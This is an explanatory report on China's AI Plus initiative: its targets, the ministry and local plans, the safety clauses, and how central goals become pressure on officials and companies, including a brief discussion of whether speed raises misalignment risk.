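# China's AI Catch-Up Goals and the AI Plus Initiative: Does State Pressure Speed Up Deployment?

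## What does it mean to say that the Chinese state accelerates AI?

The AI Plus initiative is China's national campaign to embed artificial intelligence in industry, science, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, set out the campaign and its goals through 2035 in its August 2025 *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. The "plus" refers to combining AI with a sector, such as manufacturing or healthcare, and comes from the 2015 Internet Plus campaign. China's leadership also has the broader aims of making the country self-reliant in technology, above all in advanced chips, and catching up with the most capable American models.

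Officials now describe the campaign as moving from pilot projects to whole sectors. According to *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, the government has set up more than 30 national pilot bases, where companies test AI applications and turn the results into standards. The government plans to deepen the campaign through 2030.

### The claim and its rival

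On one account, these priorities make Chinese developers release models sooner, and make companies, hospitals and government offices adopt them more widely, than they otherwise would. In 2025, analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, described state-owned enterprises and local governments rushing to adopt the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, despite heavy debts, partly because provincial authorities wanted to attract investment and look competent.

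The rival account starts from the state's strong powers over companies, but the state can also use those powers to slow companies down. The internet regulator prevented the wide public release of large language models for most of 2023. According to reports that the Carnegie Endowment analysts cite, authorities in Zhejiang province began screening investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's leaders after the company's success, and some DeepSeek staff surrendered their passports.

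The same analysts fit both accounts into a theory of cycles, in which China's leaders loosen controls and treat technology as a source of growth when they feel technologically behind, then tighten controls when they feel strong. They loosened controls after OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed how far Chinese developers had fallen behind. The analysts acknowledge that the theory gives no clear forecast for the period after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, because confidence in Chinese AI then rose while the economy stayed weak.

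A policy accelerates AI when it makes a release or rollout happen earlier than it otherwise would have, and slows AI when it makes one happen later. Suppose a hospital installs a diagnostic model in March that it would have bought in December without a state campaign, so the policy has sped up deployment by nine months. If a regulator's review then keeps an improved version from the hospital for half a year, the state has also slowed deployment of the same product there. The policy may also have had no effect, if the hospital had already signed the contract and its director merely relabelled the purchase as AI Plus.

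### Capability speed and deployment speed

Capability speed is how fast models improve. For example, a chatbot might solve a geometry problem this spring that it got wrong last spring. Deployment speed is how fast people and organisations put models to use, as when a city starts answering its complaints line with a chatbot that may have been on the market for a year.

The State Council's AI Plus Opinions are mainly about deployment. Most of the text covers six fields of application, while improving models is one short item among eight on supporting conditions, alongside data, computing power and talent. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policymaking at Carnegie, argues in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that this emphasis probably shows what the party wants most, because he expects the campaign to be its largest effort to direct scarce money, chips and skilled people.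 He concedes that he cannot rule out a large, less public programme aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task.

An analysis from the Jamestown Foundation (2025), another American research institute, rejects the view that the Chinese state puts applications first. It traces central directives on original innovation back to 2018 and local AGI programmes back to 2020, and treats wide deployment and frontier research as two mandates that reinforce each other. It argues that deployment brings commercial value and political legitimacy, while breakthroughs bring self-reliance. The two sides disagree about what the leadership wants, and neither side's evidence settles how fast AI development or deployment moves as a result. A push for deployment could even slow progress in capability, because although paying users bring developers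 revenue for research, the chips used to serve them cannot train the next model at the same time.

### The actors

The Chinese Communist Party has authority over the government. In April 2025, its general secretary, Xi Jinping, urged the Politburo, the party's top policymaking body, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. In a speech at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he encouraged open-source work and wider application of AI, and called for AI to remain under human control at all times (Xinhua, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance*, 2026).

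The State Council turns such priorities into national documents. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency under the State Council, coordinates AI Plus. Sheehan identifies the NDRC as the actual author of the Opinions. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) runs industrial policy for AI and issues some security warnings.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and public AI services, so it is the agency most likely to slow AI down. But some agencies both promote and regulate AI. The CAC co-wrote MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a plan to spread AI through factories, with the NDRC and several ministries. The NDRC, in turn, was the second agency to sign the CAC's 2023 rules on generative AI. The order of signatures is a rough guide to an agency's influence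 in Chinese government, and Carnegie Endowment analysts read the NDRC's position as a sign that economic concerns had gained weight relative to control.

Provinces and cities do much of the practical work, and they adapt the campaign to what they already have. Liaoning, a province in the north-east, responded to AI Plus with a plan to join the heavy industry of Shenyang to the technology companies of Dalian. Chongqing, in the south-west, has issued its own five-year plan for AI, with robots and industry-specific AI agents among its priorities. (An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, using software, files and accounts.)

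State-owned enterprises are easier for the central government to reach. SASAC, a commission of the State Council, supervises the largest of them and has given them about 100 model uses of AI across 20 sectors, according to Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation* (2026). In one of these, the steelmaker China Baowu uses an AI system to control its furnaces, from mixing the raw materials to removing the slag. Sheehan doubts that such companies are best placed to spread a new technology, since they are not known for technical talent or nimbleness.

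Private developers build most of the leading models. DeepSeek has ties to a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models; the start-up Moonshot makes Kimi; and Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, makes GLM. None of them answers to the NDRC as a government department would. The best Chinese start-ups have traditionally avoided state contracts and their paperwork, according to Sheehan, and earlier campaigns advanced technology mainly because private investors rushed into whatever field the government had named.

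### How a document moves people without being law

China's *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*, in force since 2012, list fifteen types of official document. Officials use an "opinion" to put forward views on an important issue and ways to handle it, and a "notice" to pass on what lower bodies must carry out. Plans and implementation schemes are not among the fifteen types, so officials can issue them as attachments to a notice. The State Council issued its 2017 AI development plan this way, as the plan's title shows in *China AI Policy*, zh-ai-community's index of official documents.

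A plan sets goals and priorities for several years, and an implementation scheme turns a goal into tasks for a particular sector. Under MIIT's scheme for the software industry, for instance, more than 20,000 large software companies would have AI development platforms by 2028, as ChinaTechNews reported in *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

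None of these is a law. Horsley explains in *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents* that the Legislation Law covers statutes, State Council regulations and the formal rules of ministries and local governments. A vast number of other official documents fall outside it, although people generally consider them binding. The AI Plus Opinions impose even less on companies, which can ignore them without breaking the law. The State Council addressed them to provincial governments and central ministries, and filled them with verbs such as "encourage", "support" and "explore".

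State AI plans can change what people do because officials and investors read them as a sign of what the leadership will reward. Sheehan calls this mechanism "call-and-response". The central leadership names a priority, and officials can expect better appraisals and faster promotion for almost any step that advances it. Companies follow in the hope of subsidies. After the 2017 plan, one police branch in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people through security cameras, and an economic zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund. Sheehan thinks many such projects were wasteful individually but together could advance a broadly useful technology.

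A document can also make officials less afraid to experiment with AI by giving them some political cover if an experiment fails. Sheehan calls this "policy as permission." The Opinions, in which the State Council asks for better systems for trial and error and for tolerating faults, support this reading.

The wording of central documents in general supports the same conclusion. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *CAPC-CG*, collected 337,038 central policy documents issued between 1949 and March 2023 and sorted their paragraphs by the signal each gives officials. The five signals run from "No, you cannot" to "Yes, you must", and the strongest covers targets by which superiors judge an official's performance. Three experts labelled about 6,000 paragraphs by hand, and a language model trained on their labels classified the rest. In digital transformation and in science and technology innovation,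 the most common signal was one of the milder ones, an instruction to carry out the policy flexibly and in a way that suits local conditions. The collection ends before AI Plus began, but the Opinions close with much the same instruction. So if state pressure on developers is strong, most of it must come from something other than the wording of the central text.

A Carnegie Endowment analysis described early AI Plus as a "policy meme", a rallying cry that made it easier for people across the system to gather resources for a shared goal. It was written before the Opinions came out, when no document yet divided the work among ministries. The description fits less well now that the NDRC is formally in charge of the campaign and ministries have issued their own schemes, but it is still a useful warning against reading AI Plus as a chain of command.

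### Why speed could matter for misalignment

Misalignment means an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend. Haste could make misalignment more likely, or more harmful, in four steps. Each step is a hypothesis to test against the evidence from China.

1. Developers have less time to test. Some faults appear only in long tasks or unusual situations, and a team with an early deadline may drop the slowest tests first. The step fails if developers would not have used the extra weeks for such tests anyway.
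2. More systems are exposed. A fault that would have affected one city office affects hundreds once they all install the same model, and it can do more damage in an agent with access to files and accounts than in a chatbot that only produces text.
3. Withdrawal becomes harder. Staff forget the old procedure, other software comes to depend on the new one, and an official who has reported a successful rollout has reason not to reverse it. If a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it cannot call the copies back.
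4. Rivals respond. Competitors in China or the United States may shorten their own testing to keep up. Sheehan expected American politicians to cite the AI Plus targets as proof that China has a plan to dominate, whether or not anyone can measure them.

The second and third steps depend mostly on deployment speed. The first and fourth can result from a race to release more capable models, even if few people use them. A state that sped up deployment but not capability would therefore raise different risks from one that did the reverse.

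There are reasons to doubt the chain. Early use of weak systems can reveal faults while they are still easy to fix. The State Council's Opinions also call for forward-looking risk assessment, monitoring and emergency response, and for AI in government offices to advance in a "safe, steady, and orderly fashion". Some of the campaign's promoters want its pace to vary by sector. Zhu Keli, who heads the China Institute of New Economy, told Xinhua that mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics could adopt AI first, but warned against a rush in education, healthcare and public governance. Whether officials under pressure to show results follow such advice is an empirical question.

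### What would count as evidence

A central document is evidence of what leaders want, but a rise in AI use after August 2025 is only weak evidence that their policy worked. Models improved and became cheaper over the same period, which would have attracted users under any policy. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *AI initiatives multiply after years of experimentation*, almost a decade of local experiments came before "AI+" appeared in central policy, so some of what officials now count as the campaign's results may already have been under way. Sheehan considers it impossible to completely separate a policy's effect from an industry's existing momentum.

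Evidence could partly settle whether the state accelerates AI. One sign would be a company moving a launch date forward after an official request. Another would be adoption that jumped when a subsidy began and fell when it ended. Stronger evidence would be state-owned companies with AI targets adopting the technology sooner than similar private companies without them. Comparisons between provinces are weaker evidence than they seem, because places such as Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong have more money for AI projects and more AI companies, and would probably lead without a state campaign.

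Claims that the state slows AI need the same care. A months-long delay in approving a finished model is good evidence, and so is a regulator's order to withdraw a product. A late release proves little if the developer was short of chips or the model was not ready.

Sheehan watched the 2015 and 2017 campaigns closely and believes that both had a real effect. He leaned towards expecting less from AI Plus because local governments were short of cash, private investment in Chinese AI had fallen from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, and fitting AI into a factory is much harder than connecting a restaurant to a payment app. If AI did spread quickly through the Chinese economy, he wrote, the cause would be an economic recovery, cheaper and simpler technology, or the persistence of Chinese entrepreneurs. He also thought that documents of this kind have most of their effect within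 about two years, so his forecast for AI Plus can be tested in late summer 2027.

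## What has the state asked for, and by when?

China's central government has set AI goals with deadlines since 2017. The first goals concerned the strength of Chinese technology and the size of the AI industry. Since August 2025, most new numerical goals have concerned use, such as the spread of AI agents or the number of software companies using AI coding tools.

### From leading the world to using AI everywhere

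The State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan sets goals in three steps, according to *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan' (2017)* (2017), a translation by DigiChina, a Stanford University project. By 2020, Chinese AI should keep up with advanced levels elsewhere. By 2025, some Chinese technologies and applications should lead the world. By 2030, China should be "the world's primary AI innovation center".

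Each step also had a target for the size of the industry. The State Council wanted the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, with related industries exceeding 10 trillion yuan by 2030. The core industry would have to grow about 21% a year from 2020 to 2030 to meet these targets. The State Council acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

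MIIT followed within five months with a three-year action plan, dated 12 December 2017. The plan, which appears in DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020*, gave companies and officials more immediate guidance and some concrete metrics for progress. So ministries were already turning broad central plans into plans with their own numbers before AI Plus.

In April 2025, Xi called on the Politburo to "win the advantage" in AI. Four months later, the State Council set new target dates in its AI Plus Opinions. By 2027, the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70%, and AI should be broadly and deeply integrated with the campaign's six fields. By 2030, the rate should exceed 90% and the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth. By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and smart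 society. The two percentages are the only numerical targets in the Opinions.

The change from 2017 matters for distinguishing capability speed from deployment speed. Officials can help meet a target for the size of the AI industry by building up a few strong companies, but penetration rises only when many people and organisations get the products. In the Opinions, the State Council also asked for stronger basic research, more efficient training and better handling of complex tasks, but it set no deadline for these or for reaching any particular level of model capability.

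### What the 70% target covers

The target combines very different products. The State Council's examples of smart devices include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables, and the same rate covers AI agents. The rate might therefore count a family that never uses the assistant built into its new phone alongside a company that has changed how it works by letting an agent pay its invoices.

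The State Council did not say whether the rate is a share of people, devices or companies. It also gave no starting figure, so readers cannot work out from the Opinions how much faster than usual adoption would have to grow. Part of the rise would come without a campaign, because people replace phones and computers every few years and manufacturers now build AI into the new ones.

The timetable puts most of the effort at the beginning. It gives officials about 28 months from publication, until the end of 2027, to reach 70%, and three more years to add another 20 percentage points. A slower second phase is normal for a new technology, because the last users are usually the hardest to persuade. Still, the pressure on officials to show results should be greatest in 2026 and 2027.

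### The Five-Year Plan and the October 2026 Opinions

The 15th Five-Year Plan, whose outline dates from March 2026, made AI Plus part of the national plan for 2026 to 2030. The government will "fully implement" the campaign and "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications", according to the translation in *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* from EUCLERA, a technical assistance project on Chinese legal reform. The planners repeated the six fields and added examples. AI would help regulate the power grid and forecast renewable output. Pupils would have AI learning companions, teachers would have AI assistants, and local clinics would use AI to support diagnosis.

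The planners set no numerical target for any of these uses, though they did so for other technology, including 500,000 new base stations for an advanced form of 5G. Perhaps they thought the Opinions had already set the adoption targets, or that nobody could yet measure adoption reliably.

In the plan's most urgent language, the planners promised "unconventional measures" (also translated as "extraordinary measures") to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI models are not on this list. The measures affect AI through chips and basic software, so they belong more to the drive for self-reliance than to AI Plus.

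The planners wrote that China would speed up breakthroughs in core AI technologies and actively explore "pathways towards general AI". This partly supports the Jamestown Foundation's view that the leadership wants frontier research as well as applications. But "explore" is one of the milder verbs in Chinese planning, and the planners set no date for general AI. More broadly, they want China to lead or jointly lead in more fields of science and technology by 2030, which is a vaguer goal than the 2017 ambition to be the world's main centre of AI innovation.

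On 9 October 2026, the party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly published *中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见* ("Opinions on Developing New Quality Productive Forces"), which sets out how China should base its growth on technological innovation and higher productivity. It ranks higher than the AI Plus Opinions, which the State Council had issued alone. In the tenth of the new document's 19 items, the two bodies tell officials to implement AI Plus fully, speed up the use of AI phones, connected cars and humanoid robots, and vigorously promote AI in every industry.

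This item has no numerical target and no deadline. The Central Committee and State Council also told officials to adapt to local conditions, treat sectors differently, and avoid blind investment. A separate item on market regulation calls for stronger governance of AI and fewer on-site inspections. These are compatible if regulators can monitor companies well through data, but a company that wanted less supervision could cite the call for fewer inspections.

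### How the campaign multiplies

In December 2025, four months after the State Council's Opinions, MIIT and seven other bodies completed their plan for manufacturing, which MIIT published in January 2026. By 2027, they want manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models. They also want 1,000 high-level industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets, 500 typical uses that other factories can copy, and 1,000 "benchmark enterprises", companies that serve as examples for their industry.

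Officials can meet some of these targets more easily than others. MIIT promises to "select" 1,000 benchmark enterprises, and could partly do this by choosing companies that already use AI well. Developers can release 1,000 agents without many factories adopting them. Whether officials meet the goal of three to five models depends on what "deep" use means. None of the numbers measures what a factory gains from AI, such as fewer defects or lower energy use, although MIIT also wants a system of metrics for monitoring and evaluating applications.

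MIIT is asking for only a small number of general models, which gives developers an incentive to be among the few that manufacturers settle on. That could mean getting their products into factories early. MIIT also told officials to guide companies towards complementary strengths and prevent "rat race" competition, which is a likely result of developers hurrying.

MIIT issued its plan for the software industry in September 2026. Xinhua's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026) describes it as a two-stage plan to reshape the industry's competitiveness. The business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) gives the first-stage targets in a fuller summary, *工信部印发《“人工智能+软件”专项行动实施方案》* (2026). By 2028, AI coding tools and development platforms should reach 20,000 software companies above an official size threshold (some English reports give "more than 20,000"). The ministry also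 wants 100 projects to upgrade software companies with AI, 100 benchmark applications of agent software in key industries, and at least five high-quality open-source projects. The second stage, which runs to 2030, has no comparable figures for adoption.

The software plan would also make the products more autonomous. 崔 (2026), in *“人工智能+软件”专项行动实施方案印发*, reported for Science and Technology Daily that MIIT wants software to move from "passive response" to "active execution". For example, an accounting program might detect an overdue bill and pay it without waiting for a clerk to press a button. The 100 benchmark applications would work this way.

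On 2 December 2026, the housing ministry and other authorities issued the newest sector plan, a set of guidelines for AI in urban governance covering areas such as urban renewal, construction supervision and the management of municipal facilities. According to Xinhua's *China seeks to empower urban governance with AI* (2026), the ministries want "a number of" flagship projects by 2030, along with ways of running cities that other places can copy. They want large city clusters, such as the one around Beijing and Tianjin, to go first, and they encourage local authorities to seek venture and private capital.

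| Document | Published | Main number for AI | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan | July 2017 | Core AI industry above 1 trillion yuan | 2030 |
| AI Plus Opinions | August 2025 | Penetration of smart devices and agents above 70%, then above 90% | 2027, then 2030 |
| AI + Manufacturing | January 2026 | 3 to 5 general models in deep use, 1,000 agents, 1,000 benchmark enterprises | 2027 |
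| 15th Five-Year Plan outline | March 2026 | None for AI adoption | None for AI adoption |
| AI + Software | September 2026 | 20,000 software companies, 100 benchmark agent applications | 2028 |
| Opinions on New Quality Productive Forces | October 2026 | None | None |
| AI in urban governance | December 2026 | None; "a number of" flagship projects | 2030 |

The two MIIT plans set the most detailed targets, with deadlines about two years away. Sheehan estimates that documents of this kind have most of their effect within a similar period. The more senior documents, such as those from the Central Committee, are vaguer, so a local official who wants to know what to count will learn more from the ministry's plans.

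### Are these orders or expectations?

The Five-Year Plan's main table has 20 indicators, of which eight are marked "binding" and twelve "anticipatory". The binding ones cover years of schooling, carbon emissions, clean energy, air and water quality, forests, grain and energy production. According to EUCLERA's translation, the government will divide responsibility for the binding indicators among particular bodies. For the anticipatory indicators and for industrial development, it will create favourable policies and laws and leave more of the work to others.

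No indicator measures the use of AI. The nearest is core digital industries' share of GDP, which should rise from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030. Like the other two innovation indicators, it is anticipatory rather than binding, so officials are less clearly answerable for the spread of AI agents than for binding targets such as forest cover.

The AI Plus percentages are not in this table, and the State Council set no penalty for missing them. State media also present them fairly loosely. Xinhua reported in December 2026 that adoption "could pass 90 percent" by 2030, which sounds more like a forecast than an order.

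A target's formal status shows who has a written duty, but it is only a rough guide to how much pressure officials feel. They cannot ignore a target just because it is an expectation. GDP growth is an anticipatory indicator too, and hardly anyone thinks Chinese officials have been indifferent to it. The Five-Year Plan also requires every region and department to report on its progress as an important part of its work reports to the Central Committee, so a provincial leader might have to explain a weak AI programme even if no rule said how many agents the province should have.

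Responsibility for AI Plus is spread across many bodies. The NDRC coordinates the initiative, and the State Council told all regions and departments to ensure "tangible results" but did not assign individual items to named ministries. The Opinions therefore do not identify who would be responsible if penetration missed the end-of-2027 target. The October 2026 document gives the NDRC and the party's central office for financial and economic affairs the task of monitoring and evaluating work on new quality productive forces, of which AI is only one part.

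The wording of the Opinions is more insistent. The English translation, which is about ten pages long, uses "accelerate" or "accelerating" 23 times. Fifteen of these uses are in the items on the six fields of use, including six on industry. Only one is directly about developing general AI models, in a request for research on more efficient ways to train and run them.

But Chinese planners use the word "accelerate" freely. In the Five-Year Plan, the government also promises to accelerate the use of bamboo as a substitute for plastic. The cases where they chose more cautious wording are more informative. The State Council wanted AI in medical diagnosis and health insurance to advance "in an orderly fashion", and used the same phrase for upgrading city infrastructure. In the Five-Year Plan, the wording for large models in government work is "safe, prudent, and orderly". The leadership seems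 to want more speed in factories and laboratories than in hospitals and government offices.

### What the safety clauses ask for

Item 14 of the Opinions is the main safety clause in the AI Plus campaign. The State Council used it to call for stronger protection of algorithms, data, infrastructure and applications, along with risk assessment, monitoring, emergency response and a warning system. It named the risks of algorithmic bias, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and black-box models, whose reasoning people cannot inspect.

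Suppose a hospital's AI assistant makes up a safe dose for a drug. Under a working system of this kind, somebody would notice the error, warn other hospitals that use the same assistant, and take it offline until the developer had corrected it. The State Council asked for all of these functions but did not say which agency should run them, how quickly they should react or when they should be ready. It also asked for an "inclusive and prudent" approach that varies with the kind and level of risk, but left others to decide which systems count as high-risk.

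Item 14 does not list misalignment as a risk. The closest risks it lists are hallucination and black-box models, since an operator who cannot inspect a model's reasoning may not notice that it is pursuing the wrong aim. The item includes no explicit request to test whether an agent stays within its instructions or accepts being stopped. A ministry could interpret the general call for assessment as covering such tests, or could leave them out.

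The clause is harder to interpret because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, meaning protection from accidental harm, and security, meaning protection from deliberate harm, according to a translator's note to the Opinions. The translator had to choose between the two each time and translated the heading of item 14 as "Boost security capability levels", though it could equally refer to safety.

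Because *anquan* covers both security and safety, an official can report progress on the same clause by encrypting an office's data and keeping hackers out, without testing whether its new agent deletes the wrong files. Elsewhere in the Opinions, the State Council used the word for disaster prevention, workplace safety and public security, where it wanted more use of AI. Some of the language about safety is therefore a reason to deploy AI faster.

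"Controllable" is similarly ambiguous. In October 2026, the Central Committee and State Council repeated the call for monitoring, warning and emergency response, so that AI would be "safe, reliable and controllable". But in the Five-Year Plan's passage on computing, "controllable" describes a supply of hardware and software that does not depend on foreigners. A chip can be controllable in this sense even if the model running on it behaves unpredictably.

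The call for tolerance of trial and error appears in item 10 of the Opinions, which lists measures to help developers build applications, such as pilot bases and incentives for opening up places to use AI. Besides giving officials the political cover that Sheehan describes, it may encourage them to report failed experiments instead of hiding them, which would help safety. The effect depends largely on which faults superiors will forgive. The item sets no limit, so the tolerance could cover both a chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours and an agent that leaks medical records.

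The Five-Year Plan has a somewhat fuller list of safeguards. The planners promised stronger systems for registering algorithms, making them transparent and assessing their security, and a system for managing risk throughout the life of an AI product. They also wanted rules on how developers, operators and users share liability. If a city's AI agent cancelled a resident's benefits by mistake, such rules could decide whether the city or the developer had to pay, and the prospect of paying might make both more careful before launch. The plan's research priorities include interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its answers.

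The sector plans contain more practical measures. In its manufacturing plan, MIIT asked for work on detecting deepfakes and inputs designed to fool a model. It also wanted AI to explain its results better and hallucinate less, and it wanted guidelines for companies to report and share information about risks. Another item covers registering agents, checking their identity and managing what they can access. Limiting access could reduce the damage from a misaligned agent, because an agent without permission to change a furnace's settings cannot overheat it. But MIIT only proposed to explore these measures for agents, and it listed them under the growth of the agent business.

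The software plan comes closest to setting a requirement for how AI systems behave. Wang Weiwei, a deputy director at MIIT, said products should have "controllable behaviour" and leave a record that people can trace from beginning to end, as 崔 reported. Wang also said companies should build in safety requirements and put them into practice at the same time as the rest of the plan. If companies do this, they could deploy quickly without testing less. However, the published targets count tools, projects and applications, not the agents that meet the requirement.

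### Does any safety goal have a number or a date?

A few of the goals for AI governance have dates. In the 2017 plan, as translated by DigiChina, the State Council wanted the first ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020. It wanted initial AI laws and the "formation of AI security assessment and control capabilities" by 2025, and a more comprehensive body of law and ethics by 2030. One of the 2027 goals in MIIT's manufacturing plan is a comprehensive improvement in safety and security governance. But nobody specified how much assessment or improvement would be enough, so officials could declare either goal met with little evidence.

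Neither Item 14 of the AI Plus Opinions nor the safety passage in the October 2026 Opinions contains a number or a date. The goals in the 2017 plan, the AI passages of the Five-Year Plan and the safety items for manufacturing also have no numerical safety target. This omission is clearest in manufacturing, where MIIT set figures for models, agents, datasets, uses and companies, but none for safety tests or reported accidents.

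One possible defence of having no numerical target for safety is that safety is harder to count. A target of 1,000 safety assessments might produce hurried paperwork. China also has binding rules on public AI services, and a rule that applies to every product does not need a target. A company that must pass a review before launching a chatbot faces a stronger demand than any in the Opinions.

This defence is reasonable for public chatbots but weaker for systems that factories or government offices use internally. For those, the sector plans mostly offer standards and guidelines that ministries have yet to write. Some safety targets would also be fairly hard to fake. MIIT could require an outside team to test each of the 1,000 industrial agents before a factory connects it to machinery, or set a maximum time for shutting down a faulty one. Without such targets, a local official can show a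 superior how many agents are in use in the area, but has no comparable figure for how many have been tested.

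## How does a target set in Beijing become pressure on a company?

A national AI target usually passes through a ministry, a province and a city before it affects a company. Along the way, officials turn it into things they can count or pay for, so a national goal may reach a start-up as a discount on its computing bill. The company can refuse the discount. Most of the pressure falls on the officials, who need companies to help them show results.

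### From the State Council to a company's budget

After the State Council set its 70% goal, MIIT added its own targets for factories and software companies. Ministries sometimes deal with companies directly. For example, in a notice translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, officials listed 22 computing technologies they wanted to advance by 2026 and invited companies to apply for subsidies.

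Lower levels of government do most of the work of turning a national target into pressure on companies. The five-year plans of China's 31 provincial-level governments mention AI more than 1,400 times, according to People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026). Eighteen of these governments wrote their own arrangements for AI Plus across its six fields. Twenty-seven plan to build high-quality datasets and 23 plan to strengthen or optimise computing infrastructure, but only 17 focus on models and algorithms.

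Chongqing ranks as a province, so its plans go straight to its districts and counties. In June 2026, its municipal government sent them *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), a plan to make the city a computing hub. The targets for 2027 are 100 uses of AI, more than 10,000 companies that use computing power, and 100,000 petaflops of AI computing capacity that the city can allocate among users. (A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second.) The city also made specific offices, such as its big-data bureau, responsible for particular tasks, so their heads have clearer duties than anyone had under the AI Plus Opinions.

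City departments then fund these plans through subsidies. 上海市经济信息化委 (2026), Shanghai's commission for the economy and information technology, invited companies to apply for AI subsidies and gave the national AI Plus strategy as its first reason. Each company then decides whether to apply, ignore the offer or move to a city with a better one. Wang, Zhu and Lu (2026) describe a software company from neighbouring Jiangsu that set up a joint venture in Shanghai because the city offered subsidies and found it a partner with computing power. Xinhua's magazine Outlook Weekly published their article, *警惕算力招商内卷* ("Beware of involution in using computing power to attract investment").

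### How superiors judge local officials

Party committees control the careers of Chinese government officials. A provincial committee, for example, decides who becomes mayor in most of the province's cities, after its organisation department has assessed the candidates. Superiors set officials targets for economic growth, public order, pollution and much else. Some targets count more than others, and a serious failure to keep public order can cancel out good results on other targets.

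Officials often supply the figures used to judge them. Under the one-child policy, mayors who reported slower population growth were more likely to be promoted, although their superiors could not fully check the reports. A target for AI agents would have the same weakness if the mayor's own staff did the count.

The promotion tournament is the best-known theory of how this system motivates local officials. Superiors cannot easily tell whether a province grew because its governor worked hard or because the whole country boomed. Comparing provinces lets them remove some of the effect of national conditions, which all governors share. If the best performers then win the few higher posts, every governor has a reason to beat the others, not just reach the target. A governor whose province reached 72% on some measure of AI adoption would look good if neighbouring provinces reached 68%, but poor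 if they reached 80%.

The main early evidence comes from *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005), a study of the careers of China's top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995. Leaders with better economic results were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. The finding held up under several checks, but it could also be explained by the party sending officials it already favoured to provinces with good prospects.

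*Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu, 2012) reached a different result for the rank of Central Committee members. It found no evidence that strong growth earned anyone a higher rank at any party congress of the reform era, according to a passage quoted in Good Authority's *How to get ahead in China's Communist Party*. Education, the revenue a province collected and ties to top leaders mattered much more. The two studies disagree about what the leadership rewards, although they also measured different things, since a governor can keep a job or win a better one without rising in the party's inner ranking.

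Strong economic growth may also improve a provincial leader's chances of promotion more if the leader has ties to top politicians. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim studied provincial leaders from 1993 to 2009 in *Complementary Roles of Connections and Performance in Political Selection in China*. They found that growth was associated with promotion, and more strongly for leaders who had previously worked alongside top politicians.

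The evidence for cities is also disputed, which matters because cities run many of the AI subsidies. *Are Factions Self-Enforcing Contracts* (2016) reviews earlier research and describes the evidence that growth affects careers as more robust at lower levels of government, although the effect is not always a promotion. In *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021), the economist Michael Wiebe reported no correlation between growth and promotion in data he collected on the leaders of prefectures, the level between province and county that includes most large cities. The simple version of the theory, in which the leader of the fastest-growing place gets promoted, therefore now has less support, but it remains plausible that performance helps some officials at some levels.

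None of these studies tested whether AI targets affect promotion. Local officials might hurry even if the tournament theory is wrong, as long as they believe AI results will help them. An official who depends on a patron could promote AI to show loyalty to the patron's priorities. Revenue, which mattered in the results of Shih and colleagues, gives officials another motive. The Yicai editorial *以市场化机制解决算力供给结构性矛盾* (2026) argues that local governments want computing centres for their share of the taxes and for what the centres add to local GDP.

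### How a target grows on the way down

Officials who compete with their neighbours have a reason to set higher targets than they receive. A higher target looks ambitious and leaves a margin in case some localities below them fall short. Chinese speakers call this *cengceng jiama* (层层加码), or adding weight at every level.

Only the national goal in the example below is real; the rest is invented. Each of three levels raises the percentage by a few points and moves the deadline three months earlier.

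| Level | Target for AI penetration | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| National goal | 70% | End of December 2027 |
| Invented province | 73% | End of September 2027 |
| Invented city | 76% | End of June 2027 |
| Invented district | 80% | End of March 2027 |

Suppose the district has 2,000 companies, of which 700 already used AI at the start of 2026, and that officials measure penetration as the share of companies using AI. To meet the national goal, the district would need 700 more companies to use AI within 24 months, or about 29 a month. To meet its own target, it would need 900 more within 15 months, or 60 a month. Most of that increase comes from the earlier deadline, since reaching 80% by the national deadline would require only about 38 companies a month.

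If the district divides the work equally among ten neighbourhood offices, each must find six companies a month. An office that has found only four by the last week may count a company whose manager opened a chatbot account and never used it. The reported rate would rise without much real deployment.

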